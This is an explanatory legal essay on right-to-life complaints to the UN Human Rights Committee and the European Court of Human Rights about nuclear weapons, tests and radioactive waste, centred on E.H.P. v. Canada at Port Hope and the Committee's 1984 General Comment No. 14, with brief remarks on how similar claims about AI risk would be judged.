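# Right-to-life claims over nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and radiation, and what they predict for AI

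## The right to life and what a complainant must prove

Under international human rights law, the right to life forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and obliges them to take steps to protect people's lives. The two versions that matter here are Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a United Nations treaty of 1966, and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) of 1950. Since 1980, people living beside radioactive waste, near planned missile bases or within reach of nuclear test sites have complained under one treaty or the other that their governments were putting their lives at risk, but they have almost always lost.

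One of the bodies that rejected complaints about nuclear weapons, the UN Human Rights Committee, had already condemned the weapons. *Nuclear weapons and the right to life* (1984), by the Committee's experts, who monitor the Covenant, counted the design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today". It said states should ban the weapons and treat even making or possessing them as a crime against humanity. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the Committee rejected a complaint from 6,588 Dutch citizens about nuclear missiles. It rejected another from two residents of Tahiti about French tests in *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), and one about the possible use of nuclear weapons by NATO in *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006). The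 Tahiti decision repeated the 1984 condemnation a few lines after finding that the two complainants could not bring the case.

In all three cases, the Committee held that the people complaining were not "victims" in the sense the procedure requires, so it did not decide whether keeping, testing or planning to use nuclear weapons breaks the Covenant. This conflicts less than it seems to with what the Committee said in 1984, when it was addressing every state about a class of weapons. In a complaint, it has to decide whether one state has wronged particular people, and in *E.W.* it remarked that the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about disarmament. The distinction also matters for artificial intelligence, because anyone who thinks a government is failing to protect lives from AI could bring that claim to the same bodies, under much the same rules.

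### The two complaint systems

The Human Rights Committee can examine an individual's complaint against a state only if the state has joined both the Covenant and a second treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Most parties to the Covenant have joined the Protocol, but of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, only France and Russia have. The Committee calls a complaint a "communication" and the person who brings it the "author". The Committee consists of independent experts and is separate from the UN Human Rights Council, whose members are governments.

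How far a state must obey the Committee is open to argument. Under the Protocol the Committee "shall forward its views" to the state and the individual, but no article requires the state to carry them out. In *General Comment No. 33 on Obligations of States Parties* (2009), the Committee conceded that it is not, as such, a judicial body. But it called its decisions (known as Views) an "authoritative determination" and argued that states which have accepted the procedure in good faith must use whatever means they have to give effect to them. It also acknowledged that some states have refused to accept its Views and that most states have no legislation to bring them into national law. One of the Committee's members presses governments to comply, and a refusal goes on the public record. While a complaint is pending, the Committee can also ask the state not to take an action that would do irreparable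 harm, such as an execution.

The 1984 text was a general comment, and general comments carry even less weight in an individual case. In them the Committee publishes its reading of an article of the Covenant for all states. The Dutch complainants in *E.W.* conceded that the 1984 comment was not a ruling on any individual complaint. In 2018 the Committee replaced it with *General comment No. 36*, its current reading of Article 6.

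Until late 1998, an applicant in the European system went first to the European Commission of Human Rights, which decided whether the complaint was admissible and, if it was, gave an opinion on whether the state had broken the Convention. The case could then go to the European Court of Human Rights. The Commission's opinions did not bind the Court, but its refusals to admit a complaint were final, and the Court could not consider new complaints that the applicant had not first put to the Commission. *L.C.B. v. The United Kingdom* (1998) took more than five years under this system. The applicant, who had had leukaemia as a child and whose father had served at British nuclear tests, applied in April 1993. The Commission admitted part of her complaint in November 1995 and gave a unanimous opinion against her a year later, and the Court ruled in June 1998. Since the Commission closed, the Court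 has decided both whether complaints are admissible and whether the state broke the Convention.

The Court's judgments are binding because states that join the Convention undertake to abide by them. A win before the Court in Strasbourg therefore carries more legal weight than a win before the Committee in Geneva.

### The hurdles

In both systems, the body first decides whether it may hear a complaint at all (admissibility), then whether the state broke its duty (the merits). Most of the nuclear complaints ended at admissibility. The admissibility rules that matter for these cases concern time, domestic remedies and victim status, while others, such as the rule against anonymous complaints, are minor.

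A body can judge a state only for what happened after the state accepted its authority. The United Nations' *Chapter IV*, the human rights part of its treaty register, records that El Salvador, for example, accepts complaints to the Committee only about events that began after it ratified the Protocol. A complainant can sometimes overcome this limit by showing that an old violation has continuing effects. The rule is a problem for people whose disease develops slowly. L.C.B.'s father served at tests in 1957 and 1958, but Britain did not accept individual complaints until January 1966.

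Complainants must also exhaust domestic remedies, which means first trying whatever effective remedies national law offers. For example, a prisoner who says that guards are withholding his medicine must ask a national court to order them to hand it over, if such an order would get him the medicine. The rule gives the state a chance to put things right before an international body steps in. Under the Protocol, the rule does not apply where the remedies take unreasonably long, and a state that relies on it should name the remedies it has in mind. But in *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982), a complaint about radioactive waste (reprinted in Robb, *International Environmental Law Reports*), the Committee would not assume that litigation would take too long when the complainant had never started any.

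The complainant must also be a victim. Under the Human Rights Committee's test in *E.W.*, the state's act or omission must either have already affected the person's enjoyment of the right or be about to, for example because of an existing law, a court decision or an official practice. In a case that DevelopmentAid reported in *Netherlands violated child's right to privacy through DNA storage, UN committee rules* (2026), the complainant was a victim because the state had stored his own DNA profile, whereas a campaigner who simply disliked DNA databases would not have been. Neither system accepts an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. The Committee said in *E.W.* that thousands of people may complain together, provided that each of them is a victim.

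The second half of the victim test, which covers harm that has not happened yet, is the difficult one for nuclear cases. The threatened violation must be close and probable enough to count, a requirement known as imminence. Neither body rejects a claim just because the harm is in the future. A person whom a state is about to deport to a country where he may be executed can complain before he is deported. But in its 2018 general comment the Committee wrote that the risk in such cases must be personal, and that the general conditions in a country are not enough except in the most extreme cases. A nuclear danger is usually general, since everyone in the region shares it.

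Lawyers for the Dutch and the Tahitian complainants both argued that the Committee should not decide how serious a threat is at the admissibility stage, because that requires weighing evidence, which belongs to the merits. The Committee did not accept this in either case. In practice, complainants must go a good way towards proving the danger before they can get a hearing on whether it is lawful.

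A complaint that reaches the merits must first show that the state owed the person a duty. When the state has not killed anyone, the claim rests on a positive obligation, which is a duty to take steps to protect life. For instance, the police must protect a witness whom a gang threatens to kill. In *L.C.B.* the European Court of Human Rights described this as a duty to take "appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of those within its jurisdiction". The Committee requires states to take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies, so long as the measures do not put a disproportionate burden on the state. Under both standards, a state that did what one could reasonably ask of it has complied even if somebody dies.

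How much the authorities could reasonably be expected to do depends on what they knew, or should have known, at the time. Police who have received three reports of a man's threats against his wife can be expected to do more than police who have received none. The judges in *L.C.B.* therefore looked at the information available to British officials between 1966 and 1970, the year doctors diagnosed the complainant's illness.

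Finally, the complainant must prove causation, which has two parts. The danger must have caused the harm, or at least have created a real risk of it, and the step that the state failed to take must have been capable of making a difference. If prison doctors neglect to test a man for tuberculosis and he dies of a burst blood vessel that no test would have found, their neglect did not cause his death. On the Committee's reading, a state can violate Article 6 by exposing people to a foreseeable threat to life even if they survive. But someone who blames the state for an existing illness has to connect it to the exposure, which is hard to do with radiation.

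### Dose, delay and the single patient

Ionising radiation, which nuclear explosions and radioactive waste give off, carries enough energy to damage the DNA in living cells. Scientists express a person's dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the energy the body absorbs, the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. A sievert is a large dose, so most figures are in thousandths of one, or millisieverts. Natural sources such as radon gas, rocks and cosmic rays give the average person between two and three millisieverts a year. Nuclear operations are usually allowed to add at most one millisievert a year to the dose of a member of the public.

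Someone who receives about 1,000 millisieverts or more in a short time may fall ill within hours or days, and a doctor can identify radiation as the cause. Lower doses don't cause immediate illness, but they raise the chance of cancer later. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most regulators follow, assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by about five percentage points per 1,000 millisieverts. On that assumption, 100 millisieverts adds half a percentage point to a risk of dying from cancer that is already around 20 per cent in rich countries. Below about 100 millisieverts, the effect is so small that scientists still disagree about its size.

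Applying such figures to a particular person requires knowing that person's dose. The reliable way to measure it is with a badge worn at the time; otherwise experts have to estimate it from measurements of the surroundings. Nobody had measured the individual dose of L.C.B.'s father. The Court concluded that it could not be known with certainty whether he had been exposed to dangerous levels, and this uncertainty did not help his daughter's claim.

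The delay between exposure and illness makes injury even harder to prove. Leukaemia can appear within a few years of exposure, but most other cancers take ten years or more, and the added risk lasts for decades. In April 1996, a few months after the last French test, counsel for the Tahitian complainants conceded to the Human Rights Committee that cancers might take 10 to 30 years to appear, which meant that her clients could not yet point to any illness from those tests. The complainant in *E.H.P.* had earlier argued that suing in national courts was futile because a court would want proof of injury and the injury would take too long to appear.

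Doctors generally cannot tell from a tumour whether radiation caused it, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 100 millisieverts. About 2,000 of them would have died of cancer anyway, and on the assumption above the radiation adds 50 deaths. Chance alone could change the total by nearly as much, so a study of these people might well find no effect. If a million people received the same dose, there would be 5,000 extra deaths. A good study should detect that increase, but it could not identify which deaths radiation caused. The probability of causation is the share of cases due to the exposure, which here is about 2.4 per cent. A court that asks whether radiation more probably than not caused a given death would therefore have to dismiss every one of these claims, including those where radiation did cause the death.

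An earlier question is whether a statistical pattern reflects cause and effect at all. The European Court relied on an English case that addressed it. In 1990 the physician Martin Gardner reported that children from Seascale, a town near the Sellafield nuclear plant, were more likely to develop leukaemia if their fathers had received relatively high radiation doses at the plant before the children were conceived. Two people who had fallen ill sued the plant's operator. The judge ruled against them after sitting for ninety days and hearing more than thirty expert witnesses. He accepted that the association was strong on its face. But studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found no significant rise in leukaemia, and he thought that chance, combined with an infection that spread as newcomers moved into a remote area, was at least as plausible an explanation.

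Some legislatures have dealt with the problem by passing laws that presume, when an exposed person has a listed illness, that the exposure caused it. Mashimo's *French Compensation System for Victims of Nuclear Tests* describes this presumption as a major point of contention in France.

### The main international decisions

| Year and case | Body | Danger alleged | Ground of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
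| 1982, *E.H.P. v. Canada* | Human Rights Committee | Radioactive waste stored in a town | Inadmissible: domestic remedies untried |
| 1993, *E.W. v. Netherlands* | Human Rights Committee | Preparations for nuclear cruise missiles; other nuclear weapons on Dutch soil | Inadmissible: not victims, no existing or imminent violation |
| 1995, *Tauira v. France* | European Commission of Human Rights | Renewed underground tests in the Pacific | Inadmissible: not victims, too little evidence of harm or likely harm |
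| 1996, *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* | Human Rights Committee | The same tests | Inadmissible: not victims, no real threat shown |
| 1998, *L.C.B. v. United Kingdom* | European Court of Human Rights | No warning to parents after the father's service at nuclear tests | No violation: causal link not established, no reason for officials to act at the time; an older complaint fell outside the Court's jurisdiction |
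| 1998, *McGinley and Egan v. United Kingdom* | European Court of Human Rights | Lack of access to test radiation records (a claim about fair hearing and private life) | No violation: available procedure for obtaining records not used |
| 2002, Dutch application no. 23698/02 | European Court of Human Rights | Possible use of nuclear weapons by NATO | Inadmissible: no appearance of a violation |
| 2006, *Aalbersberg v. Netherlands* | Human Rights Committee | Dutch position that using nuclear weapons can be lawful | Inadmissible: not victims, no existing or imminent violation |

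## Radioactive waste at Port Hope: E.H.P. v. Canada (1982)

Port Hope is a town on Lake Ontario, about 100 kilometres east of Toronto. The Eldorado mining company opened a plant there in the 1930s to refine radium. About ten years later the plant switched to uranium, which it supplied to the United States military for uses including the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Eldorado later became a Crown corporation, owned by the Canadian state. According to The Canadian Press' *Port Hope’s radioactive past fuels pushback against proposed nuclear reactor* (2026), the plant dumped contaminated soil, rock and building material across the town over several decades. Most of it ended up as backfill, but some went into roads, parks, schools and houses.

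In April 1980 the woman who chaired the Port Hope Environmental Group complained to the Human Rights Committee that radioactive waste in the town threatened residents' lives. The Committee issued its decision under the initials E.H.P., and Robb reprints it in full. Her complaint had an advantage over the later ones about missiles, because the waste was already there, next to the homes of people she could name.

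### The complaint

By her account, Eldorado put nuclear waste in dumps inside the town between 1945 and 1952. Residents took the material, without knowing what it was, to use as fill or to build their houses, and the extent of the contamination came to light only in 1975. The Atomic Energy Control Board, the federal nuclear regulator, then began a clean-up. Between 1976 and 1980 it dug out waste at about 400 locations and moved it to sites 6 to 200 miles away.

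Those sites then stopped taking waste from Port Hope. The complainant blamed politics, saying that no other constituency wanted the waste and the federal government would not face the problem. The Board itself estimated that about 200,000 tons remained in the town, in eight "temporary" disposal sites close to houses. One site was about 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

She said the emissions in Port Hope exceeded the Board's own safety levels. They included radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into buildings and can cause lung cancer when inhaled. She argued that the waste threatened the right to life of Port Hope's current and future residents, because too much radiation causes cancer and genetic defects. She complained on behalf of herself, 129 residents who had authorised her to act for them, and "present and future generations" of the town. She wanted the Committee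 to urge Canada to move all the waste to a permanent site away from people.

The Committee never checked whether her claim about the emissions was true. The Canadian government told the Committee that radiation at the eight sites did not endanger anyone's life, now or in the future, although it had committed to cleaning them up.

### Why she had not gone to court

Members of her group had spent five years writing to and meeting the Board's staff, legislators and ministry officials, but had not sued anyone. She gave several reasons why a lawsuit would have been futile.

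She argued, among other things, that a court would act only on proof of injury, and injuries from long exposure to low levels of radiation take many years to appear. The government replied that she could ask for an injunction, a court order that would make the owners of the sites deal with the waste. Seven of the sites had private owners, and Eldorado owned the eighth. To get the order, she would have to prove that the radiation threatened life. That is easier than proving that it had already made somebody ill, because an expert can measure radiation decades before a tumour appears. The government's answer was reasonable but incomplete, because she would still have had to prove in court a danger that the government denied.

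She also argued that winning would not get the waste moved, because only the government could provide a disposal site and the Board had no power to make it do so. In its first reply, in December 1980, the government said that if she won an injunction it "would consider the possibility" of helping the owners to comply. The Committee evidently found this too vague, because in April 1982 it asked whether the government could assure it that the help would come. The government answered in July that if a court ordered the removal of soil, it would offer the owners "every possible assistance". It added that a court might order only better fencing, in which case the owners would need little or no help, and that it could not give an unqualified undertaking in answer to an abstract question. It also said that the search for a disposal site was already under way and that practical and technical difficulties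 had caused the delay.

She also argued that nobody could sue in a Canadian court on behalf of unborn people. The government did not dispute this, but said that nobody could complain to the Committee on their behalf either, because the Optional Protocol gives no such right. However, when the government described the injunction, it referred to proof of a threat to "present and future generations", which implies that a living person could raise the danger to later residents as part of her own case.

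Finally, she said that a lawsuit would take a long time and the waste would stay in place throughout. The government admitted that proceedings could be lengthy, especially with appeals. But the Protocol excuses a complainant only from remedies that take *unreasonably* long, and the government argued that nobody could tell before a case began whether it would take that long. She replied in February 1981 that any delay was unreasonable because quick action might save lives.

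The Committee also asked about suing the Board itself. A court can issue a writ of mandamus, which orders a public body to carry out a legal duty. The government maintained that the Board had no legal duty to clean up the sites, but said that the complainant, who disagreed, could ask a court to decide. It added that she could sue Eldorado or the Crown for nuisance, a claim that someone's use of land is harming the neighbours. It also pointed to the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which had just come into force.

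### What the Committee decided

On 27 October 1982 the Committee declared the complaint inadmissible. It said the case raised "serious issues" about the obligation of states to protect human life under Article 6(1), which suggests that it thought radioactive waste near homes could engage the right to life. But it did not say what Canada owed the residents or whether Canada had done enough.

The Committee accepted that the complainant could bring the case for herself and for the residents who had authorised her. It did not require her to show that anyone was ill, or how likely anyone was to become ill. In the later nuclear cases, by contrast, it required an existing or imminent violation and found none. The difference is probably that the Port Hope residents lived beside the source of the danger, whereas a missile base threatens a whole country through a war that may never happen. But the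 Committee ruled on standing in one sentence and gave no reasons, so later complainants had little to rely on.

The Committee rejected the case because she had not exhausted domestic remedies. It said she could sue the owners of the seven private sites and seek an injunction. She could also seek compensation and an injunction against Eldorado, the Crown or both over Eldorado's site, and ask a court to determine whether the Board had a duty to act. The Committee could not conclude that these proceedings would take unreasonably long.

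### The unborn as complainants

The Committee said it did not need to decide whether anyone could bring a complaint on behalf of future generations, because living residents could bring this one. It treated the complainant's mention of future generations as "an expression of concern" that helped show how important the matter was.

A complaint by people who do not exist yet faces real obstacles. The Protocol allows complaints from individuals who are subject to a state's jurisdiction and claim to be victims. A person who will be born in 2080 is not yet subject to any state's jurisdiction and cannot authorise a representative, and nobody can say who will live in Port Hope by then. A complaint for all of them would also look much like an *actio popularis*. But radioactive waste can stay dangerous after everyone now alive has died. If only the living can complain, a state can impose a risk on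 later residents, none of whom can object before the decision is made.

At Port Hope the question made little practical difference to the complainant, since removing the waste would have protected both current and future residents. It would matter if their interests differed. Suppose a state builds a waste store that will be safe for eighty years and then leak. Nobody living next to it today could show that they were in danger, and the people it will endanger later could not complain.

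The Committee left open whether future generations could be complainants, and this affected the case. If they had counted, Canada would have had to name a remedy they could use in its courts, and the complainant had said there was none. The remedies the Committee listed were all for living plaintiffs. In its 2018 general comment, the Committee counted environmental degradation among the gravest dangers to the right to life, both for people alive now and for those born later, but this statement does not let anyone complain on behalf of future generations.

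### A remedy that did not exist when she complained

Section 7 of the Charter protects everyone's "right to life, liberty and security of the person", and a person whose Charter rights the government has infringed can ask a court for a remedy. Section 7 was therefore the closest match in Canadian law to the right she was relying on in Geneva. But she sent her complaint on 11 April 1980, and the Charter did not come into force until 17 April 1982. By then, the Committee had already sent the government its questions, eight days earlier. The government first mentioned the Charter in July 1982, and the decision contains no reply from her about it.

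The summary that Robb prints above the decision implies that she had neglected this remedy, since it lists Section 7 among the things she "could also have invoked". The Committee itself wrote only that she "could *now* also invoke" the Charter. It had already found by then that she had not exhausted the older remedies, so the complaint would have failed even if Canada had never adopted a Charter.

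It is still debatable whether a remedy that arrives so late should count. Counting it gives the state a new chance to put things right itself, which is the point of the exhaustion rule, but it could also let a state defeat a pending complaint by creating a remedy while the complainant waits. The European Court of Human Rights normally considers the remedies that existed when the applicant applied, although it makes exceptions. It was also unclear in 1982 whether Section 7 would oblige a government to clean anything up. When a coalition called Operation Dismantle used it to challenge cruise missile tests a few years later, the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the claim as too speculative.

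### Was the ruling fair?

The lawsuits that the Committee listed could plausibly have got the waste at Eldorado's site moved. The state owned the company and the Crown could be sued as well, so an order to remove the waste would have fallen on the same government that had failed to find a place for it. The complainant had only her own prediction that a lawsuit would be useless. If a prediction were enough, the exhaustion rule would exclude few complaints, because most people who complain to an international body expect to lose at home.

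The ruling is harder to defend for the seven private sites. An owner under a court order to remove thousands of tons of radioactive soil would have had nowhere to take it until the government opened a disposal site. The Committee responded that the government would offer the owners "every possible assistance", but left out the government's statement that it could give no unqualified undertaking. Its reliance on mandamus is also weak, because E.H.P. would have had to establish in court a duty that the government said did not exist. Courts exist to settle such disputes, and a judge might have agreed with her, but she could not count on this remedy.

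The Committee could have split the complaint, sending E.H.P. to the Canadian courts over Eldorado's site and keeping her claim about the government's failure to provide a disposal site. An injunction against a private owner could not have fixed that failure. The Committee would then have had to decide whether the right to life obliges a state to find somewhere to put dangerous waste, and perhaps it did not want to decide that in a case where no national court had established the facts.

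The Committee took thirty months to decide that she should have gone to the national courts first. It can reconsider a complaint refused for this reason once the complainant has tried those courts, but starting again is a heavy burden for someone who believes that the ground under her neighbours' houses is giving them cancer.

### The clean-up

Later events support one of the complainant's claims, that the lack of a disposal site was the main obstacle. Removals after the 1975 discovery took away about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated material but left a much larger volume behind, according to *How Did We Get Here?* (2026), an account by the federal clean-up programme, the Port Hope Area Initiative. In 1989 residents formed a group to work out a solution with the government. In March 2001, more than eighteen years after the Committee's decision, the federal government signed an agreement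 with the local municipalities to clean up the waste and store it in two purpose-built mounds. One mound is in Port Hope itself, so the waste did not go as far away as the complainant had asked.

The agreement also reversed the position the government had taken in Geneva in 1980, that the site owners were legally responsible and its own clean-up was voluntary. The government now accepts responsibility for old waste whose original owner no longer exists or cannot be held liable, according to the *2026-27 to 2030-31 Corporate Plan Summary* (2026) of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the federal corporation in charge of the work.

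The cleanup turned out to be much bigger than first estimated. Fahey, Palmeter and Blanchette (2013), in *Finally Underway*, gave a target of 1.7 million cubic metres for Port Hope and neighbouring Clarington together, and AECL now puts it at roughly 2.7 million. The Port Hope mound began taking waste in 2018 and had received over 2.7 million tonnes by May 2026, according to Port Hope Area Initiative's *Port Hope’s Long-Term Waste Management Facility* (2026). That is more than thirteen times the 200,000 tons in the complaint, though the complaint covered only the eight temporary sites, while the mound also holds soil from the harbour, the town landfill and people's gardens. Even so, the complainant had probably understated the amount of waste.

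The Port Hope clean-up has a budget of C$2.6 billion, and its director of communications told The Canadian Press that it was "pretty much the largest environmental cleanup" the country had ever undertaken. The smaller project in Clarington is finished. By June 2026, workers in Port Hope had completed sixteen of the nineteen major sites and expected to finish the other three by 2027.

Private homes are taking longer. The Port Hope Area Initiative reports that it tested almost 6,000 private properties and found waste at over 1,200 homes and road allowances (the strips of public land along roads). It had cleaned and restored close to 400 private properties and was working on a little over 100 more. AECL says about 1,200 private properties still need work, but that looks like the original total, not the number left. The completion date for the whole project is now 2032, though an old page on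 AECL's website, *Port Hope Area Initiative*, still gives 2024.

To reduce the amount of digging, the contractor has asked the regulator to raise the permitted level of arsenic, another contaminant in the soil. This would take some properties off the cleanup list. The town council voted unanimously for the change in October 2024, but AECL complains that regulators have been slow to respond.

In June 2026 the government also changed the 2001 agreement so that owners can leave waste in the ground until they have a reason to dig. Port Hope Area Initiative's *Update to the PHAI Legal Agreement* (2026) states that Canada will be responsible for the waste for 80 years longer than before. AECL puts the new total at up to 100 years after the storage mound closes, up from 20. But owners will gradually take on more of the costs. During the clean-up the federal government pays for everything. For the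 first 20 years afterwards, an owner who digs up waste will pay for the excavation and for restoring the property, and the government will pay to remove and store the waste. After that the owner will also pay for transport, and the mound will no longer accept non-radioactive contaminants such as arsenic.

So this agreement will give people who are not yet born some protection, which is more than the complainant could get for them from the Committee. They will also help pay to remove waste that a state-owned company left there before their parents were born. Because the agreement is a contract between governments, a future resident would probably depend on the municipality to enforce it.

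Ontario has announced plans to build one of the world's largest nuclear power plants at Port Hope. Faye More, who heads a local committee on health concerns and grew up in a house built with contaminated material, sent a petition against the plant to Canada's auditor general in June 2026. She told The Canadian Press that court action was also possible.

### Did the waste make people ill?

*An ecological study of cancer incidence in Port Hope, Ontario* (Chen, Moir and colleagues, 2013), the main published comparison of cancer rates in the town, covered new cases among residents from 1992 to 2007. The overall cancer rate was about the same as in Ontario, in Canada and in areas with similar social and economic conditions, as were the rates of childhood cancer and leukaemia. Women in Port Hope had significantly more lung cancer than women in the general population, but the difference shrank or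 lost its statistical significance when the researchers compared the town with the similar areas.

Smoking is a likelier explanation for the lung cancer result than radon, which the complaint mentioned. Smoking varies with income and education, and radon in houses should have affected men as well.

The study could have missed a real effect. Port Hope had only 16,500 people. If a certain cancer occurs in 10 of every 100,000 people each year, one would expect about 26 cases in the town over sixteen years. Chance alone could easily produce 16 or 36, so five extra cases due to radiation would not show up. The study was also ecological, meaning that it compared whole populations without measuring how much radiation each person received. If a few hundred people in contaminated houses faced a higher risk, averaging them with thousands of neighbours in clean houses would hide it. The counting also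 began seventeen years after the contamination was discovered, when some of the most exposed people had presumably died or moved away. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the limited statistical power and concluded only that there were no *large* differences in cancer rates.

Two of the four researchers worked for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the regulator that replaced the Atomic Energy Control Board. Because residents were worried, the Commission had already asked its staff to compile decades of earlier research, which they did in *Understanding Health Studies and Risk Assessments Conducted in the Port Hope Community* (2009). In a statement that year, which the Port Hope Area Initiative still quotes to residents, the Commission said that the nuclear industry had caused no adverse health effects in the town and was unlikely to cause any. A study that can rule out only large differences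 cannot show that there was no harm. The Commission also said that residents' daily intake of uranium was about a tenth of the limit recommended by the World Health Organization. That is reassuring about uranium in food, water and soil, but it does not address the radon that people breathed in their homes before 1975.

Workers at the plant are easier to study because researchers can estimate each person's dose. *Analysis of mortality in a pooled cohort*, which combines data on uranium workers in Canada and Germany, describes an earlier study of about 3,000 people who had worked at Port Hope. Their risk of lung cancer rose slightly with exposure to the radioactive particles that radon decays into, but the increase could have been due to chance. Among 4,054 workers at the German plants, a similar analysis found a statistically significant increase in cancer deaths, mostly from lung cancer.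 We can't infer much from either group about a family living in a contaminated house, where the doses were different and children were exposed too.

This evidence bears on the complainant's first reason for not suing. If she had sued for damages for illness, the evidence collected over the following thirty years would not have been enough to prove her case. Her better argument was about risk, which rested on radiation measurements in the town and the Board's own safety limits. Some residents still want health monitoring. Autumn Woolsey told The Canadian Press that she had repeatedly asked for it during the years of testing, excavation and restoration on her family's property, and that nobody had carried it out.

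## The Human Rights Committee's 1984 comment on nuclear weapons

The UN Human Rights Committee adopted its first general comment on the right to life, General Comment No. 6, on 27 July 1982, three months before it rejected the Port Hope complaint. The comment dealt with subjects such as disappearances and the death penalty, but it also had a few lines on war, which the chairman later quoted in the Committee's *Letter dated 9 April 1986* (1986). The Committee wrote that states have a "supreme duty" to prevent wars, and that efforts to avert war, "especially thermonuclear war", are the most important guarantee of the right to life. In November 1984 it based a second comment, General Comment No. 14, on those lines.

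### The seven paragraphs

The new comment is about a page long. The UN Human Rights Committee began by restating its 1982 position that the right to life is the supreme right and that no state may suspend it, even in a public emergency. The Covenant lets states suspend some other rights, such as freedom of assembly, when an emergency threatens the nation. The Committee added that the right to life is also in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and is basic to all other rights. In the second paragraph, it repeated the duty to prevent wars, which kill thousands of innocent people every year.

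The comment first mentions weapons in its third paragraph. The Committee was still deeply concerned about deaths from conventional weapons, but it noted that governments from every region had told the UN General Assembly they were worried about weapons of mass destruction. These weapons threaten lives and absorb money that could meet economic and social needs, particularly in developing countries. The Committee probably started from what governments had said out of caution, because it had no mandate on disarmament.

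In the fourth paragraph the Committee shared this concern and made its best-known statement, that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life. It called this "evident" and gave no estimate of how likely a nuclear war was. It also warned that the weapons might be used not only in a war but also through "human or mechanical error or failure". The Committee gave no examples, but there had been recent false alarms. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into the computers of the American missile-warning system, which then showed a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip set off similar alarms.

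If an error can start a nuclear war, keeping the weapons puts people at risk in peacetime, even if no government ever intends to use them. Without the point about accidents, one could argue that a missile in its silo harms nobody until a government decides to fire it.

The Committee's view in the fifth paragraph was that even if no nuclear weapon explodes, the threat of one creates suspicion and fear between states, which makes them less likely to respect human rights in general.

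In the sixth paragraph, the Committee wrote that states should prohibit the production, testing, possession, deployment and use of nuclear weapons and recognise these acts as crimes against humanity. Finally, it appealed to all states, "whether Parties to the Covenant or not", to take urgent steps, alone and by agreement, to rid the world of the weapons. The United States and China, two of the main nuclear powers, were not parties in 1984.

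### Why an individual could not enforce it

Most of the comment describes the world as the Committee saw it: wars kill people, nuclear weapons are dangerous, and states distrust each other. The ban is a proposal, since "should be prohibited" implies that states had not yet prohibited the weapons. The word "recognized" is a little less clear, because it could imply that possession was already a crime, but the Committee cited no law that made it one. The nearest precedent was a 1961 General Assembly resolution, which declared that a state using nuclear weapons commits a crime against mankind. That resolution covered only use, and the Assembly cannot make binding criminal law.

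The only existing duty the Committee named was the duty to prevent wars, which is too open-ended for an individual to enforce. A government that keeps nuclear missiles will say they prevent war by deterring an attack, a protester will say they make war more likely, and the comment gives a judge no basis for deciding who is right.

The Committee did not write that a state violates Article 6 by possessing or testing nuclear weapons. It also did not say what a state owes to someone who lives beside a missile base or downwind of a test site, such as a warning, medical care or compensation. If it had written that states must measure radiation in villages near their test sites and give the residents the results, a villager who received no results would have had a specific failure to complain about.

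A complainant could still build an argument from the comment, as the Dutch and Tahitian complainants later tried to do. The argument would be that states must protect life and nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to it, so a state that keeps them is failing in that duty. The obstacle to bringing such a claim is the victim test.

A danger can be enormous for mankind but small for each person. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any year and would kill a billion people, about a fifth of everyone alive in 1984. That averages a million deaths a year, which would put nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to life. But the average person's risk of dying this way in a given year would be one in 5,000, a risk few lawyers would call imminent.

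### Adoption and date

The UN Human Rights Committee adopted *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984) on 2 November 1984, at its 563rd meeting, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Human Rights Committee* (1984), a covering note by the Secretary-General. The UN library's entry for the Committee's own document, *General comments under article 40, paragraph 4, of the Covenant* (1984), also gives 2 November. The UN refugee agency's Refworld database and other collections mistakenly date the comment 9 November, probably because the covering note carries that date.

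The Committee adopts general comments by consensus, so the published text does not show that members disagreed about this one. *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons* (Clark 2018) relays a report by Manfred Nowak, who wrote a standard commentary on the Covenant, that the French and Austrian members nearly broke the consensus before giving way. Roger Clark is a law professor who worked on the Marshall Islands' court cases for nuclear disarmament, so he is not a neutral observer. The French member's doubts were not officially those of France, but the French government soon made its own view known.

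### How governments received it

Within three weeks, the comment reached the General Assembly's Third Committee, where all UN members discuss human rights. Italy's delegate spoke about it on 20 November, according to the General Assembly's *Summary record of the 45th meeting* (1984). She praised the 1982 comment as one of the most interesting the Human Rights Committee had produced, but said the new one went outside that Committee's mandate and left her delegation "surprised and perplexed".

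The West German delegate agreed the next day. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 46th meeting* (1984) records him saying that the Committee had "clearly deviated from its mandate" and had tried to develop law that was the business of other UN bodies. On 23 November the French delegate went further. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 48th meeting* (1984), he complained that experts on human rights bodies were increasingly exceeding their powers, said that disarmament lay outside the Committee's competence, and called the comment "totally unacceptable".

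West Germany's objection had the most substance. Its delegate accepted the 1982 comment, including the duty to prevent war, but said the Covenant does not settle how best to protect peace. He did not mention deterrence, but NATO governments believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace by deterring a Soviet attack, and West Germany and Italy had been receiving new American missiles since late 1983. If deterrence works, a ban could lead to more deaths. The Committee's eighteen members were experts in human rights with no special ability to judge whether it works, and they did not discuss the question in the comment.

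These governments' objection about competence is only partly convincing, though. The Covenant allows the Committee to make whatever general comments it considers appropriate, and Article 6 contains no exception for weapons. Human rights bodies regularly judge whether governments protect life in a reasonable way, for example in policing. The Committee had a weaker legal basis for appealing to states outside the Covenant, because the treaty provides for sending general comments to states that have joined it.

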